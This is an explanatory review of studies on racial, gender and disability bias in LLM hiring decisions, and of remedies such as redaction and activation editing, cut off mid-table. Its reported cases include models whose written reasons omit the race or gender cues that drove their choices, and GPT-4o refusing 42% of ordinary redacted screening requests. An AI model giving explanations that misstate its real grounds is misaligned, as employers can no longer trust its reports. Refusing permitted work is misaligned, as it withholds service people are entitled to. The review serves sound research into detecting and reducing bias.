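The method of Arcuschin and colleagues seems mostly sound. They secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise certain details, and the procedure detected 85% of these planted biases. It also correctly discarded all the biases that they had told the model to state openly. But the procedure treats a denial as a mention, so if a model writes that an applicant's race is irrelevant and then decides differently because of it, the procedure may drop the case. The published counts therefore probably miss some implicit bias, including cases where the mismatch between what the model says and whom it picks is clearest.

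This affects Grok 4.1 Fast most. In one comparison, it mentioned race in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It sometimes cited an applicant's background as an advantage and sometimes noted it but dismissed it. Arcuschin and colleagues call Grok the most transparent of the seven models, but a tester would need to count these two kinds of mention separately before agreeing.

In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) compared reasons with choices in a different way. Seven models, six of them small and open-weight, repeatedly picked one of five invented family doctors for a patient. The doctors' ratings, fees, names and other details varied independently, as in Mao and Zhao's immigration experiment. If none of these details mattered, each doctor would have a 20% chance of being picked. A woman's name raised that chance by 2.5 percentage points, and a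 Hispanic or South Asian name raised it by nearly 3 compared with a white name. A rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 raised it by 31.

The models also gave a reason of one or two sentences, normally after naming the doctor. Of 21,143 reasons, at most 0.03% mentioned gender and at most 0.03% ethnicity. Gillani and Baig contrast this with how much these details influenced the choices, with gender contributing 3.0% of the total influence and ethnicity 3.5%.

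The contrast is less striking than it looks, because a short reason has room for only the one or two most important details, and even a candid adviser would seldom mention something that counted for 3%. It would be fairer to compare how often the models mention gender with how often they mention video appointments, which counted for about as much (3.3%). If they mention video appointments in 5% of their reasons and gender in almost none, they are leaving gender out selectively.

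### Does a mismatch reveal a hidden preference?

A model might answer that sex should not count, pick the woman in 60% of matched pairs and never mention sex in its reasons. These three observations alone do not show that the model secretly prefers women.

A model that says sex should not count is stating a norm rather than describing its own choices. If it then favours women, it is inconsistent but has not said anything false about itself. Asking it to predict its choices comes closer to asking for a description. Yet a wrong prediction is poor evidence of concealment, because the model keeps no record of its earlier choices and may have no way to know how often it picks women. The distinction makes little practical difference to an employer who shares the norm, since the choices violate it whether or not the model could have predicted them.

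Word-association tests for language models imitate the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words when, say, "career" shares a key with "male" and then with "female". Psychologists have long disputed what the human test measures. Apsel and Jones summarise evidence that it may reflect how often ideas occur together in a person's surroundings more than any personal attitude. A language model has no reaction times, and Bai and colleagues themselves warn against comparing its scores with human ones.

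Results for models also depend on how the test is set up. Cohen and Kincaid stayed closer to the human version by giving models a word such as "salary" and having them file it under one of two headings, which paired career with male and family with female, or the other way round. Claude Sonnet 4's error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher when the pairing went against the stereotype. The difference was 1.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for GPT-5, too small to distinguish from zero.

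When Apsel and Jones repeated Bai and colleagues' word test with reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1's average bias score fell from 0.59 to 0.18, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's hardly changed. There were no similar drops for words with no social content, such as "cause", which is neutral in meaning but tends to appear near unpleasant things, so reasoning doesn't seem to weaken associations in general. The models that improved may have recognised a stereotype and avoided it.

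Bai and colleagues reply that nobody can list every decision in which a model might discriminate, so an association is still useful as a first warning. That is reasonable as long as the tester then measures the decisions. Bai and colleagues' own figures for Black names show that decisions should still be measured when the association score is low.

Forced choice can also make a preference appear where there is hardly any. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models, one from its answers to direct questions and one from its choices in invented dilemmas. When the models could answer "equal" or "depends" to the direct questions, they did so at least 48% of the time. Excluding those answers made the two rankings agree much better, and for Llama 3.1 405B the correlation rose from about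 0.2 to 0.7. When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because few clear choices remained.

The same model can look consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers the tester allows. Mahajan and colleagues studied values, not job candidates, but the same problem arises when models choose candidates. A model does not contradict itself if it says two nurses are equal and picks the woman only when forced to choose.

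This objection has two good replies. First, an indifferent model should pick each candidate half the time once the order is balanced, so a steady 60% still shows that the cue matters. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applies the same logic to the probabilities that a model assigns to the two answers, which show a weak leaning directly. Second, preferences also appear without a forced choice. Arcuschin and colleagues showed models one candidate at a time, and the models could have selected everyone for an interview, but race and gender still changed some decisions.

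The dispute is sharpest over *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues inferred models' values from forced choices between outcomes. The choices fitted a consistent ranking, more closely in more capable models, and the rankings placed people of some nationalities above others. The researchers took this as a sign that models are developing their own value systems.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, reproduced the consistency but found that a consistent ranking need not act as a goal. In seven models, rankings of religions, countries, animals and policies correctly predicted 94% of the choices held back for checking. Zhou and Ackerman then told each model that if its essay, translation or other text won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who did not know which was which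 preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. In contrast, simply urging the models to do well produced the better text 76.8% of the time.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that choices between imaginary outcomes are only stated preferences, because the choices have no consequences. They had 20 models choose between tasks and then begin the one they chose, and found stable preferences in these choices too. They make the same objection to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which reports that a model's dating advice changed with the sex of the person asking, although its explanation never mentioned sex.

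By this standard, most hiring audits also measure stated preferences, because nobody gets or loses a job as a result. But a screening model's whole task is to write "yes", "no" or a name, which the employer then acts on, so the model can disadvantage a candidate without having any goal of its own. The employer needs to know whether the model would give the same answer about a real applicant, which is doubtful if the model recognises the audit.

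## Finding where a preference comes from

A model's preference between candidates can come from its pretraining text, its post-training, or something it encounters while it works. The cause matters to an employer because it affects which remedy could help and whether other models are likely to share the preference. Counting the model's choices can't identify the cause, since a model may pick a woman over a man 60% of the time for any of these reasons.

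### Twenty-nine models and 177 occupations

One way to look for the cause is to give a base model and its post-trained version the same decisions. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) did this in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, as part of a test of 20 post-trained and nine base models. For each of 177 American occupations, they generated 100 candidates, drawing education, work experience and skills from public labour-market data. They made eight versions of each résumé, one for every combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not, and stated all three traits in a block of personal information.

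Each model made 70,800 forced choices between two candidates with different qualifications. As in Mao and Zhao's immigration experiment, a statistical model then estimated how much each detail, including membership of each group, affected the choice. The table shows the pooled result for the post-trained models beside the average from 169 correspondence audits of human employers between 2005 and 2020.

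| Group | Models: advantage | Models: chance against an otherwise identical rival | Human employers: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +13% | 53% | +4% |
| Black candidates | +8% | 52% | −32% |
| Disabled candidates | −6% | 48% | −41% |

All 20 post-trained models favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates, but only some favoured disabled candidates. Wang and colleagues equate the advantage for women with about one more year of education. A year of work experience counted more than four times as much as a year of education, so the same advantage equals less than three months of experience.

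The comparison with people is more convincing about the direction of a preference than about its size. Human employers could call back both applicants or neither, while the models had to reject one. The models also read an explicit statement of race and disability, which few real résumés contain. The human figure for race also varies between studies. Kline and colleagues' large audit found that applicants with distinctively Black names received about 8% fewer contacts, rather than 32%.

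The averages hide differences between strong and weak candidates. General skills raised the odds of selection more for women, Black candidates and disabled candidates than for others. Lacking work experience, which also removed those skills from the résumé, hurt women and disabled candidates more. The disability penalty was about 7% for candidates with experience and 11% for those without. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* also found little discrimination on average, but the same signals of productivity carried different weight for different groups. A tester who uses only strong résumés could therefore understate a penalty.

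### What post-training changed

Ten of the post-trained models had a base version that the researchers could test. The next table shows the weights in these matched models. Grades and general skills are in standard deviations, and the last column shows the increase as a share of the base weight.

| | Base | Post-trained | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.026 | 0.126 | 396% |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 413% |
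| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 152% |
| One year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 352% |
| One year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 326% |
| General skills | 0.074 | 0.304 | 310% |
| Grades | 0.142 | 0.496 | 249% |
| Technology skills | 0.088 | 0.295 | 235% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that post-training amplifies the role of race, gender and disability. The weights on these attributes do grow in absolute terms, but the percentage increases are large mainly because the weights started close to zero. A woman's chance of being chosen over an otherwise identical man rose from 50.6% to 53.2%.

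The base models hardly responded to qualifications either. Their choices were close to random, and the researchers left out one base model because it needed too many retries to give valid answers. The randomness matters because a weight measures a preference only relative to how random the model's choices are, as with forced choices between identical CVs.

If post-training taught a model to do the task properly and cut the randomness in its choices to a quarter, but left every preference unchanged, all the weights would quadruple, an increase of 300%. The weights for qualifications rose by 235% to 352%, so reduced randomness could also explain much of the increase in the weights for gender and race.

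Dividing each group's weight by the weight of a month of work experience cancels out the randomness, which affects both weights. Being a woman counted as much as 3.3 months of experience in the base models and 3.8 in the post-trained ones. Being Black counted as much as 2.4 months in the base models and 2.9 after post-training. The disability penalty fell from 4.4 months to 2.6.

Post-training may have made gender and race count slightly more relative to qualifications, but the base weights are too imprecise to be sure. If the true base weight for women were 0.032 instead of 0.026, which is within the margin of error, a fourfold rise would account for the whole change. The result for disability is clearer. Its weight grew less than that of any qualification, so post-training made the penalty larger in absolute terms but smaller relative to qualifications.

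The base models already leaned slightly towards women and Black candidates and slightly against disabled ones. The experiment shows that these preferences affect more decisions after post-training, but not that post-training created them. An employer who uses a post-trained model has to deal with the larger effects wherever the preferences came from. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it can't identify which steps or examples increased the effects.

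### Evidence from the training data

To find out why disabled candidates fared worst, Wang and colleagues examined the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their study whose training data is fully public. They had language models classify 110,295 safety-related examples, about 5% of one post-training dataset, and checked samples by hand. Disability came up in 4.6% of the examples, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. The gap was wider among examples containing arguments for a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

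A model may plausibly learn less about treating disabled people as equals if fewer of its training examples express that idea. But this comparison covers only three groups in one family of models, and the groups differ in many other ways. For instance, an employer might face a cost in accommodating some disabilities, and text about work will reflect that. A direct test would be to add examples about disability to the training data, repeat the post-training and rerun the same hiring decisions.

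The researchers also traced the effect of each label through Olmo 3 32B. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates the numbers that represent each word. The researchers changed one candidate's label, for example from non-disabled to disabled, and measured at each layer how far this moved the model towards choosing that candidate. The labels made almost no difference in the early layers. By the last layer, post-training had shifted the effect by +0.44 for Black candidates, +0.27 for women and −0.08 for disabled candidates. These figures have the same problem as the percentages, because a model that becomes more decisive will show larger effects in both directions.

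### A direction that represents expertise

Tracing a label in this way shows where it starts to influence the choice, but not what it changes in the model's assessment of a candidate. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, tested whether it changes how competent the person appears. They gave three small post-trained models sentences typical of an expert, such as one about having studied a topic for years, and sentences typical of a novice. They averaged the model's internal numbers at one layer for each set, $\bar{h}_{\text{expert}}$ and $\bar{h}_{\text{novice}}$, and took the difference:

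$$e = \bar{h}_{\text{expert}} - \bar{h}_{\text{novice}}, \qquad E = h \cdot \frac{e}{\lVert e \rVert}.$$

The vector $e$ is the direction for expertise. The score $E$ measures how far the model's internal numbers $h$ for a new text lie along $e$. The researchers tested whether this direction affects behaviour by adding a multiple of $e$ to $h$, or subtracting it, while the model was deciding.

In the hiring test, each model read 111 résumés for an IT job under names that suggested a Black or white man or woman, and answered "yes" or "no" to hiring the candidate. The table shows each model's share of "yes" answers.

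| Model | Expertise lowered | No change | Expertise raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The expertise direction clearly can change decisions, but that doesn't mean the models normally rely on it. In the Gemma models, accepted candidates had higher expertise scores on average than rejected ones, as we would expect if the models relied on it. In Llama, rejected candidates often scored higher, yet lowering the direction still cut the hiring rate by more than half. Directions for adaptability and collaboration also affected hiring, and most of the work-related directions Fuentes and Mueller tried were similar. The intervention may therefore change the model's general impression of a candidate, not just its impression of their expertise.

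The effects of a second direction, built from résumés that did or didn't suit the job, varied even more between models. Lowering it cut Llama's hiring rate from 95.3% to 2.7%, but Gemma 2 2B's only from 48.9% to 39.4%.

Most of the evidence about demographic bias comes from another task, in which a user asks a work question and adds a remark such as "I'm a woman". The expertise score changed with race, gender and income, but the reading level of the answers hardly changed with race or gender. In Gemma 2 2B, white and Black users got higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users, while in Gemma 2 9B, Black, Hispanic and low-income users got high scores. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, generally raised the scores but barely changed the order of the groups, which also suggests that the associations were there before it.

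Fuentes and Mueller conclude that behavioural tests can miss a bias inside the model. Their own hiring results don't support this. They write in the main text that the internal signals differed between groups, but the detailed results in the appendix show no significant difference in either expertise scores or hiring rates. Gemma 2 9B's average expertise scores for the four groups were all between 67.0 and 67.3. With 111 résumés, the margin of error around each group's hiring rate was up to 9 percentage points, so the study could also have missed a small gap in hiring.

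An internal difference is in any case weak evidence about decisions, as Abdullah X found with elite surnames that models linked to status but did not reliably favour. To show that expertise carries a bias, a researcher would need to do the following:

1. Change only the name on a résumé and confirm that both the expertise score and the decision change.
2. Keep the new name, but set the expertise score back to its value under the old one.
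3. Check whether the decision changes back.
4. Repeat the second step with a random direction of the same length, in case any disturbance has that effect.

If the decision reverts only when the researcher restores the expertise score, the name probably influences the decision through perceived expertise. Changing a model's internal numbers is also a possible remedy for bias, discussed in the next section.

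### Effects that pass through qualifications or names

Employers usually can't see inside a commercial model, but they can still use its scores to learn how group membership affects candidates. Men may score higher than women because they have more experience on average, because the model reacts to their names, or both. Comparing selection rates doesn't separate these causes. A matched pair of candidates with the same experience but different names rules out experience as the cause of a difference in their scores.

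Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, separate them. They divide the total effect of being a man instead of a woman into three parts:

$$\text{total} = \text{direct} + \text{through qualifications} + \text{through proxies}.$$

Qualifications here are education and years of experience, and the proxies are the candidate's name and home state. Suppose women applying for a job average 68 points and men 72. If the women had the men's education and experience but kept their own names and home states, they would average 71. If they had the men's names and home states as well, they would average 72. Three points of the gap then come through qualifications, one comes through proxies, and none is a direct effect of gender. This split can depend on whether the researcher changes qualifications or proxies first, so Yu and colleagues average over both orders.

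Finding where a preference comes from requires résumés in which men and women differ as they do in the population. The researchers built 60,884 résumés for five occupations, using American survey and name records, and had models score each from 0 to 100. They then estimated hypothetical average scores statistically. They examined 120 cases, each combining an occupation, a model, a résumé format and a comparison by either gender or race.

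In 53 cases, significant effects passed through both qualifications and proxies. Six cases had an effect only through qualifications and six only through proxies. In another six, direct and indirect effects cancelled out, so comparing average scores would have shown no difference. The rarer patterns need to be replicated, because 120 tests at the 5% level would produce about six false positives if there were no real effects.

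The most common finding, a direct effect, is harder to interpret. It appeared in 49 of the 80 cases in which the résumé had no photograph and didn't state the candidate's group. Yu and colleagues say that the model inferred the group from details such as the name and used it in scoring. But a model can react to a candidate's group only through something in the résumé, and an effect that passes through a name should count as a proxy effect. The method probably misses part of what an individual name conveys because it reduces variables with many values to broad categories, and it then counts the missed part as direct. An auditor should be cautious about treating the direct and proxy effects as separate.

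Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in eight of 20 comparisons, which is only modest evidence that photographs make the problem worse.

The method also can't be used to determine which differences are fair. An employer who rewards years of experience may disadvantage women who took time out to raise children, and under American law would have to show that the requirement is related to the job. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that separating qualifications from proxies is a legal and social judgement. They haven't yet tested their method on a model with a planted bias, which would show whether the method assigns the effect to the right path.

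Other intermediate steps can carry a bias too. Some hiring systems have a model summarise a résumé before it makes a recommendation. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) traces the effect of names through these summaries and attributes it mainly to the summaries' evaluative wording. A simpler check is to remove one suspected step in the chain. Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude from such a test that the wording of job advertisements changes scores through the explicit group label rather than through something else in the prompt.

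### A bias that forms during the task

A model can also develop a preference that it didn't have at the start. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed this with four invented ethnic groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The model acts as a hiring consultant in a fictional town and fills 40 vacancies, one at a time. One person from each group applies for every vacancy, and the model gets no other information about them. After each choice, it is told whether the person was a good fit, and it earns a point if they were.

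Every group was equally likely to succeed in every job, with a 90% success rate in the main version. Suppose the model happens to hire an Aima as a doctor and the hire succeeds. If it then picks an Aima for the next professional job, that hire will probably succeed too, and the model gets no evidence that a Reku would have been just as likely to succeed. By the end, it may have sent most Aima to one type of job and most Reku to another. Psychologists describe this as exploring too little before exploiting what seems to work. The model loses no points on average by doing this, because any way of distributing the jobs has the same expected score.

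The researchers measured how strongly each group was concentrated in particular types of job. Random choices gave a segregation score of 0.25, people playing the same game scored 0.84, and the leading models averaged 1.39. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 1.83. Within the same family, newer and larger models tended to segregate more. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, quotes the researchers' explanation that better models draw more precise inferences from past outcomes. Tech Brew reports that the researchers have since tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

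To check that the models had no earlier associations with the invented names, Wu and colleagues asked for single hires without feedback and pooled 400 for each model and prompt style. The scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, which the researchers compare with the random baseline. The comparison is a little generous, since random choices should produce a score closer to zero over 400 hires than over 40. Claude Sonnet 4's score of 0.23 without written reasoning could therefore reflect a slight initial association, though one far too small to explain the segregation that appeared with feedback.

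The success rate made a large difference. When only 10% of hires succeeded, GPT-4o distributed the groups almost at random, because frequent failures gave it a reason to try someone else. With more realistic success rates that varied from job to job, its score rose again to 0.82, or 0.60 when it reasoned first.

### Personal details and a bonus for diversity

Real applicants come with more information than a group name. Wu and colleagues tested how personal details affected models' choices in a different task, in which models chose refugees to resettle in Canadian cities. The refugees belonged to four real ethnic groups, so small that the models were unlikely to have strong stereotypes about them. The researchers assigned the details at random and measured how much each one reduced segregation compared with showing the ethnic group alone.

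| Details added | Average fall in segregation score |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.43 |
| Education | 0.59 |
| Age and education | 0.70 |
| Hair colour | 0.25 |
| Tattoo shape | 0.44 |
| Hair colour and tattoo shape | 0.42 |

Relevant details helped more overall, and most models came close to random assignment with them. But tattoo shape helped about as much as age, so part of the benefit may come from giving the model something other than ethnicity to connect with success or failure. Gemini and Claude still scored around 0.6 with some of the added details, so more information doesn't reliably prevent the problem.

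Back in the hiring game, telling the models to be fair, or that the town valued diversity, had limited effects. A bonus for varied hiring worked much better. If the model had already hired $n$ people from a group for that type of job, hiring another earned an extra

$$\frac{1}{1+n}$$

points. The first hire from a group therefore earned as much extra as a successful placement, and the second earned half as much. With this bonus, almost every model except Gemini segregated less than random choice would.

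The bonus changes the model's objective, so its success doesn't show that the model has stopped generalising about groups. It also reduced the number of successful hires in a version where each group was best at one type of job. An employer who copied it would be rewarding the model for taking ethnicity into account, which could itself be disparate treatment.

This kind of bias can arise only if the model sees the results of its earlier choices. That can happen in a system that keeps a memory or receives reports on how past hires performed, but not in one that assesses each applicant in a new conversation. Testing matched pairs in separate conversations would therefore miss the bias completely. The tester needs to run the whole sequence of decisions many times and measure segregation within each run before averaging. If the same group ends up in the better jobs every time, the model probably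 had the preference before the task began. If the favoured group changes from run to run, the preference probably formed during the task, and averaging each group's selection rates over all the runs would hide it.

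## Reducing the bias and checking that it is gone

Before choosing a remedy, an employer has to decide what result would count as success. Many recent models favour women and Black candidates, whom human employers have often treated worse. People who agree that discrimination is wrong can still disagree about whether to correct the models' preference.

### Equal treatment or a deliberate advantage

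Supporters of equal treatment argue that race and sex are no guide to which of two equally qualified people would do a job better. Castleman and colleagues turn this into a rule. If $R(c)$ is the set of job-relevant qualifications that candidate $c$ has, a valid screener must satisfy

$$R(a) = R(b) \;\Rightarrow\; a \sim b, \qquad R(a) \supset R(b) \;\Rightarrow\; a \succ b.$$

The screener must treat candidates with the same relevant qualifications as equal, and must prefer a candidate who has all of another's qualifications and at least one more. By this standard, favouring a woman over an equally qualified man is as much an error as favouring the man. Kitahara and Yamaguchi likewise call it an overcorrection when models given inclusive job advertisements rate non-white candidates higher.

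This rule assumes that equal CVs mean equal ability, which may not be true. If managers elsewhere are slow to promote Black employees, a Black applicant who has reached the same grade as a white applicant has probably had to perform better. A model that treats their CVs as equal then undervalues the Black applicant. Equal treatment by one employer also doesn't make up for the callbacks that the applicant loses at others.

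The main argument for leaving a preference in place, or even adding one, is that it can offset discrimination elsewhere. If other employers call Black applicants less often, a model that slightly favours them brings their overall chances closer to equal. But nobody chose the size of a model's preference or the jobs it applies to. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), five models scored candidates for Japanese jobs, and the preference for women was at least as strong for a secretary as for a finance manager. Japanese companies have long steered women into clerical work, so an employer who wanted to offset that history would be unlikely to start by favouring women as secretaries. Favouring one candidate also disadvantages another, who may never have benefited from discrimination.

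Supporters of equal treatment and supporters of a deliberate advantage both want to remove any penalty against a group that already faces discrimination, such as the one Wang, Shen and Thaler found for disabled candidates. They disagree about whether a model should favor such a group. Those who support equal treatment want no gap in matched pairs, whichever group is ahead. Those who support a deliberate advantage want a gap of a chosen size, in chosen jobs, for as long as the disadvantage lasts. In the United States, such an advantage may be unlawful if race or sex influences the decision. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, a study by Anthropic, leaves this choice to companies and governments and presents its remedies as a way to control the size of the gap.

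Even an employer who wants to help a disadvantaged group has a good reason to make the model neutral first. If the model already favors or disfavors the group by an unknown amount, the employer can't know the total effect of adding a deliberate advantage. The rest of this section therefore takes a gap of zero as the target for the model itself.

### Instructions not to discriminate

The easiest remedy, which can be used with any model, is to add a sentence to the prompt saying, for instance, that discrimination is illegal or that the model should ignore the candidate's race and sex. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Anthropic's researchers tried a range of such instructions on Claude 2, a model from 2023, using paragraph-long descriptions of people. The best two cut the average gap to about 0.15 in log-odds, which would turn a 50% chance of "yes" into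 54%. The model's answers still correlated at about 0.92 with its original ones, so the instructions hadn't made its decisions arbitrary.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still work when a request looks more like a real one. They gave models real IT résumés under names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white man or woman, and asked for a "yes" or "no" to an interview. Every request contained one of four instructions:

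- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal;
- a stern warning, taken from Anthropic's study, against favouring or penalising any group;
- a request to check for hidden assumptions;
- a long statement that favouring candidates by race is wrong in either direction.

The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. The table shows the results with details from Meta. Each figure is the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for white candidates, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions.

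| Model | Without company details | With company details |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 |

Models that had looked almost neutral therefore showed gaps of up to 12 points, despite the instructions. Women also gained an advantage over men, though usually a smaller one. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's remarks about diversity were responsible, but deleting those remarks left the commercial models' preferences about the same size. The preferences were in the same direction with details from General Motors and Palantir.

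Part of the change may come from the lower pass rate. Mistral passed 87% of candidates without company details, so a name could make little difference, but it passed only 40% with them. The details may therefore have exposed a preference that was already there. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's pass rate fell only from 75% to 59% while its gap grew sixfold.

No wording was best for every model. With company details, the stern warning left Mistral with a gap of 4 points, compared with 13 to 15 for the other three instructions. For Gemini, the same warning left a gap of 11 points, while the request to check for hidden assumptions left 5. The instructions may still have helped both models, but the study can't show whether they did because it didn't test company details without an instruction. An employer can't assume that an instruction that worked in someone else's test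 will work again.

Hoffstedde and colleagues reached a similar result in Japanese. They told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender and not to infer gender from the name. Women's average advantage fell from 0.16 to 0.14 points out of 10, a change that chance could easily explain. They tried only one wording, so a different one might work better.

An instruction can also change decisions in ways that comparing groups does not reveal. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* compares each answer with the model's blind answer, given when the prompt contains no race or gender. The next table shows the average distance in log-odds between GPT-4.1's answers and its blind answers, with and without an instruction.

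| Instruction to GPT-4.1 | Average distance from the blind answer |
|---|---|
| None | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 |
| Don't discriminate | 4.85 |
| Answer as if you didn't know race and gender | 9.24 |

The instructions reduced the differences between groups, though Black people kept an advantage, but also moved the answers further from what the model would have decided without the information. Both can happen if an instruction pushes everyone's answer towards "yes". The bias sometimes reversed. For one scholarship, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 without an instruction, and favoured women by 1.95 when asked to answer as if it didn't have the information. An employer who adds an instruction should therefore check who passes overall, as well as the gap between groups.

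### Asking for reasons first

Requiring a model to give reasons before its decision might make it focus on qualifications. This takes some extra text and time. The evidence that it removes bias is weak, and in Tan and colleagues' Singapore experiment the gap between groups widened slightly on average.

Karvonen and Marks found that asking models for reasons reduced bias under one set of conditions but not others. When the prompt included details about Meta, asking for one or two sentences of reasoning reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's racial gap from 8.4 points to almost nothing. They say the bias disappeared in the commercial models generally, but their detailed figures still show an average gap of 3.9 points for GPT-4o, down from 6.6.

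The researchers then told the models that the job was highly competitive and that only about the top 10% of candidates should pass. Gemini's gap returned to about 7 points, and GPT-4o's rose to 4.6. GPT-4o also favored women more strongly than before, passing 24% of women and 16% of men, a selection ratio of 0.67. A gap of 8 points would matter much less if the model passed nearly everyone, so a test with lenient instructions can badly understate the bias when an employer has few places.

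A model's explanations for its choices rarely mention race or gender, even when changing the candidate's name changes the decision. Requiring explanations can therefore make an employer more confident in the decisions without making them fairer.

### Removing names and other cues

Software can find the names in an application and replace them before sending the text to the model, so the original names can't influence its output. This adds a processing step and works with commercial models as well as open ones.

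Hoffstedde and colleagues tested this in the Japanese study. They took 60 real American résumés in finance and healthcare, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite them in the standard Japanese format, and gave each one 12 men's and 12 women's names. The surname was always Sato, the most common in Japan. Five models scored every version for a management or professional job and for a lower-status job in the same sector. Removing the name cut women's advantage by 0.135 points, from 0.139 to almost zero. (The starting figure differs slightly from the 0.16 above because GPT-4o is left out.)

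The two versions of each résumé differed only in the name, so removing it made them identical. Any remaining average difference in scores could only be random variation, and the scores for identical texts did differ 17% of the time. The experiment therefore confirms only that the software removed the names and that doing so didn't raise or lower scores in general. It doesn't measure how much gender information remains in the CVs of real men and women, which contain the languages, clubs and turns of phrase discussed earlier.

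The text that replaces a name can cause a model to refuse the task. When the software replaced each name with a placeholder meaning "private person", GPT-4o refused 42% of requests, and Hoffstedde and colleagues had to leave the model out of the comparison. An employer could try a random applicant number instead, and should count refusals before relying on any placeholder. Removing identities also makes it harder to monitor for bias later, unless the employer keeps group information in a separate file that the model can't read.

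Race and gender have to be removed before the conversation starts. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation* tested showing GPT-4.1 the full description, then a copy without race and gender, and telling it to consider only the copy. No significant difference between groups remained, but the model's answers were 7.25 away from those it gave when it never saw race or gender, almost twice the distance with no remedy.

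Letting the model consult a separate copy of itself worked better. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 a tool that sends a question to a new conversation, where a copy of the model sees only that question. When told to ignore race and gender, the model used the tool in only 24% of cases, and in a third of those it left words such as "she" in the question. When the researchers supplied the answer to a properly redacted question, the model nearly always followed it, and they found no significant preference for any group. An employer can get the same benefit more simply by having ordinary software remove the cues before the model sees the application, which also keeps the model from overruling the blind answer.

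Deleting languages and voluntary work from an application hides more about a candidate's background, but also removes evidence of skills. A sensible compromise is to remove everything that the job description gives no reason to consider, then ask the model in a new conversation to guess the candidate's group from what is left.

### Using both orders and allowing ties

Showing each pair of candidates in both orders cancels out the order effect but not a preference for a group, and it doubles the number of requests. In the earlier example of 200 matched pairs, X would still get 60% of the places if the employer drew lots whenever the two orders gave different winners.

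Ties can help more, if the model declares them when candidates really are equal. Let $t$ be the share of matched pairs that the model calls a tie and $p$ the share of the remaining pairs in which it picks the woman. If the employer draws lots to settle ties, women's overall share is

$$0.5\,t + p\,(1-t).$$

With $t = 0.75$ and $p = 0.6$, women get 52.5% of the places instead of 60%. The preference remains but affects fewer people.

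Castleman and colleagues found that allowing ties didn't eliminate the preference in their tests. When an award or a professional association revealed the candidates' race and sex, models picked white men over an equally qualified rival 14% of the time, and picked candidates from the other groups 24% of the time on average. Weaker models also declare ties even when one candidate is clearly better. If the employer has a recruiter break the ties, the recruiter's own preferences can affect the choice, which the next section discusses.

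### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop the model from using race and gender, wherever the information came from. They found a direction for race by comparing the model's average internal numbers for descriptions with white-associated and Black-associated names, adjusting for how much each number normally varies. Fuentes and Mueller found a direction for expertise in much the same way. Karvonen and Marks also found a direction for gender.

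If $u$ is one of these directions, with length 1, and $\bar h_1$ and $\bar h_2$ are the averages for the two groups, the neutral point is halfway between the groups:

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar h_1 \cdot u + \bar h_2 \cdot u\right).$$

While the model reads an application, the researchers replace its internal numbers $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u - b)\,u.$$

Suppose white-associated descriptions average 4 along the direction for race and Black-associated ones average 2. The neutral point is then the midpoint, 3. The edit moves résumés at 4.5 and 1.8 to 3 and leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged. The researchers applied the edit for both race and gender, at every layer of the model and every position in the text. A simpler edit that set the value to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

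They took the directions from the short invented scenarios in Anthropic's study and tested the edit on real résumés with company details. This was a demanding test because the résumés were so different from the scenarios. With the edit, the average gap was typically under 1 point and always below 2.4. The table shows the edit's effect on interview rates with Meta's details and on scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

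| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
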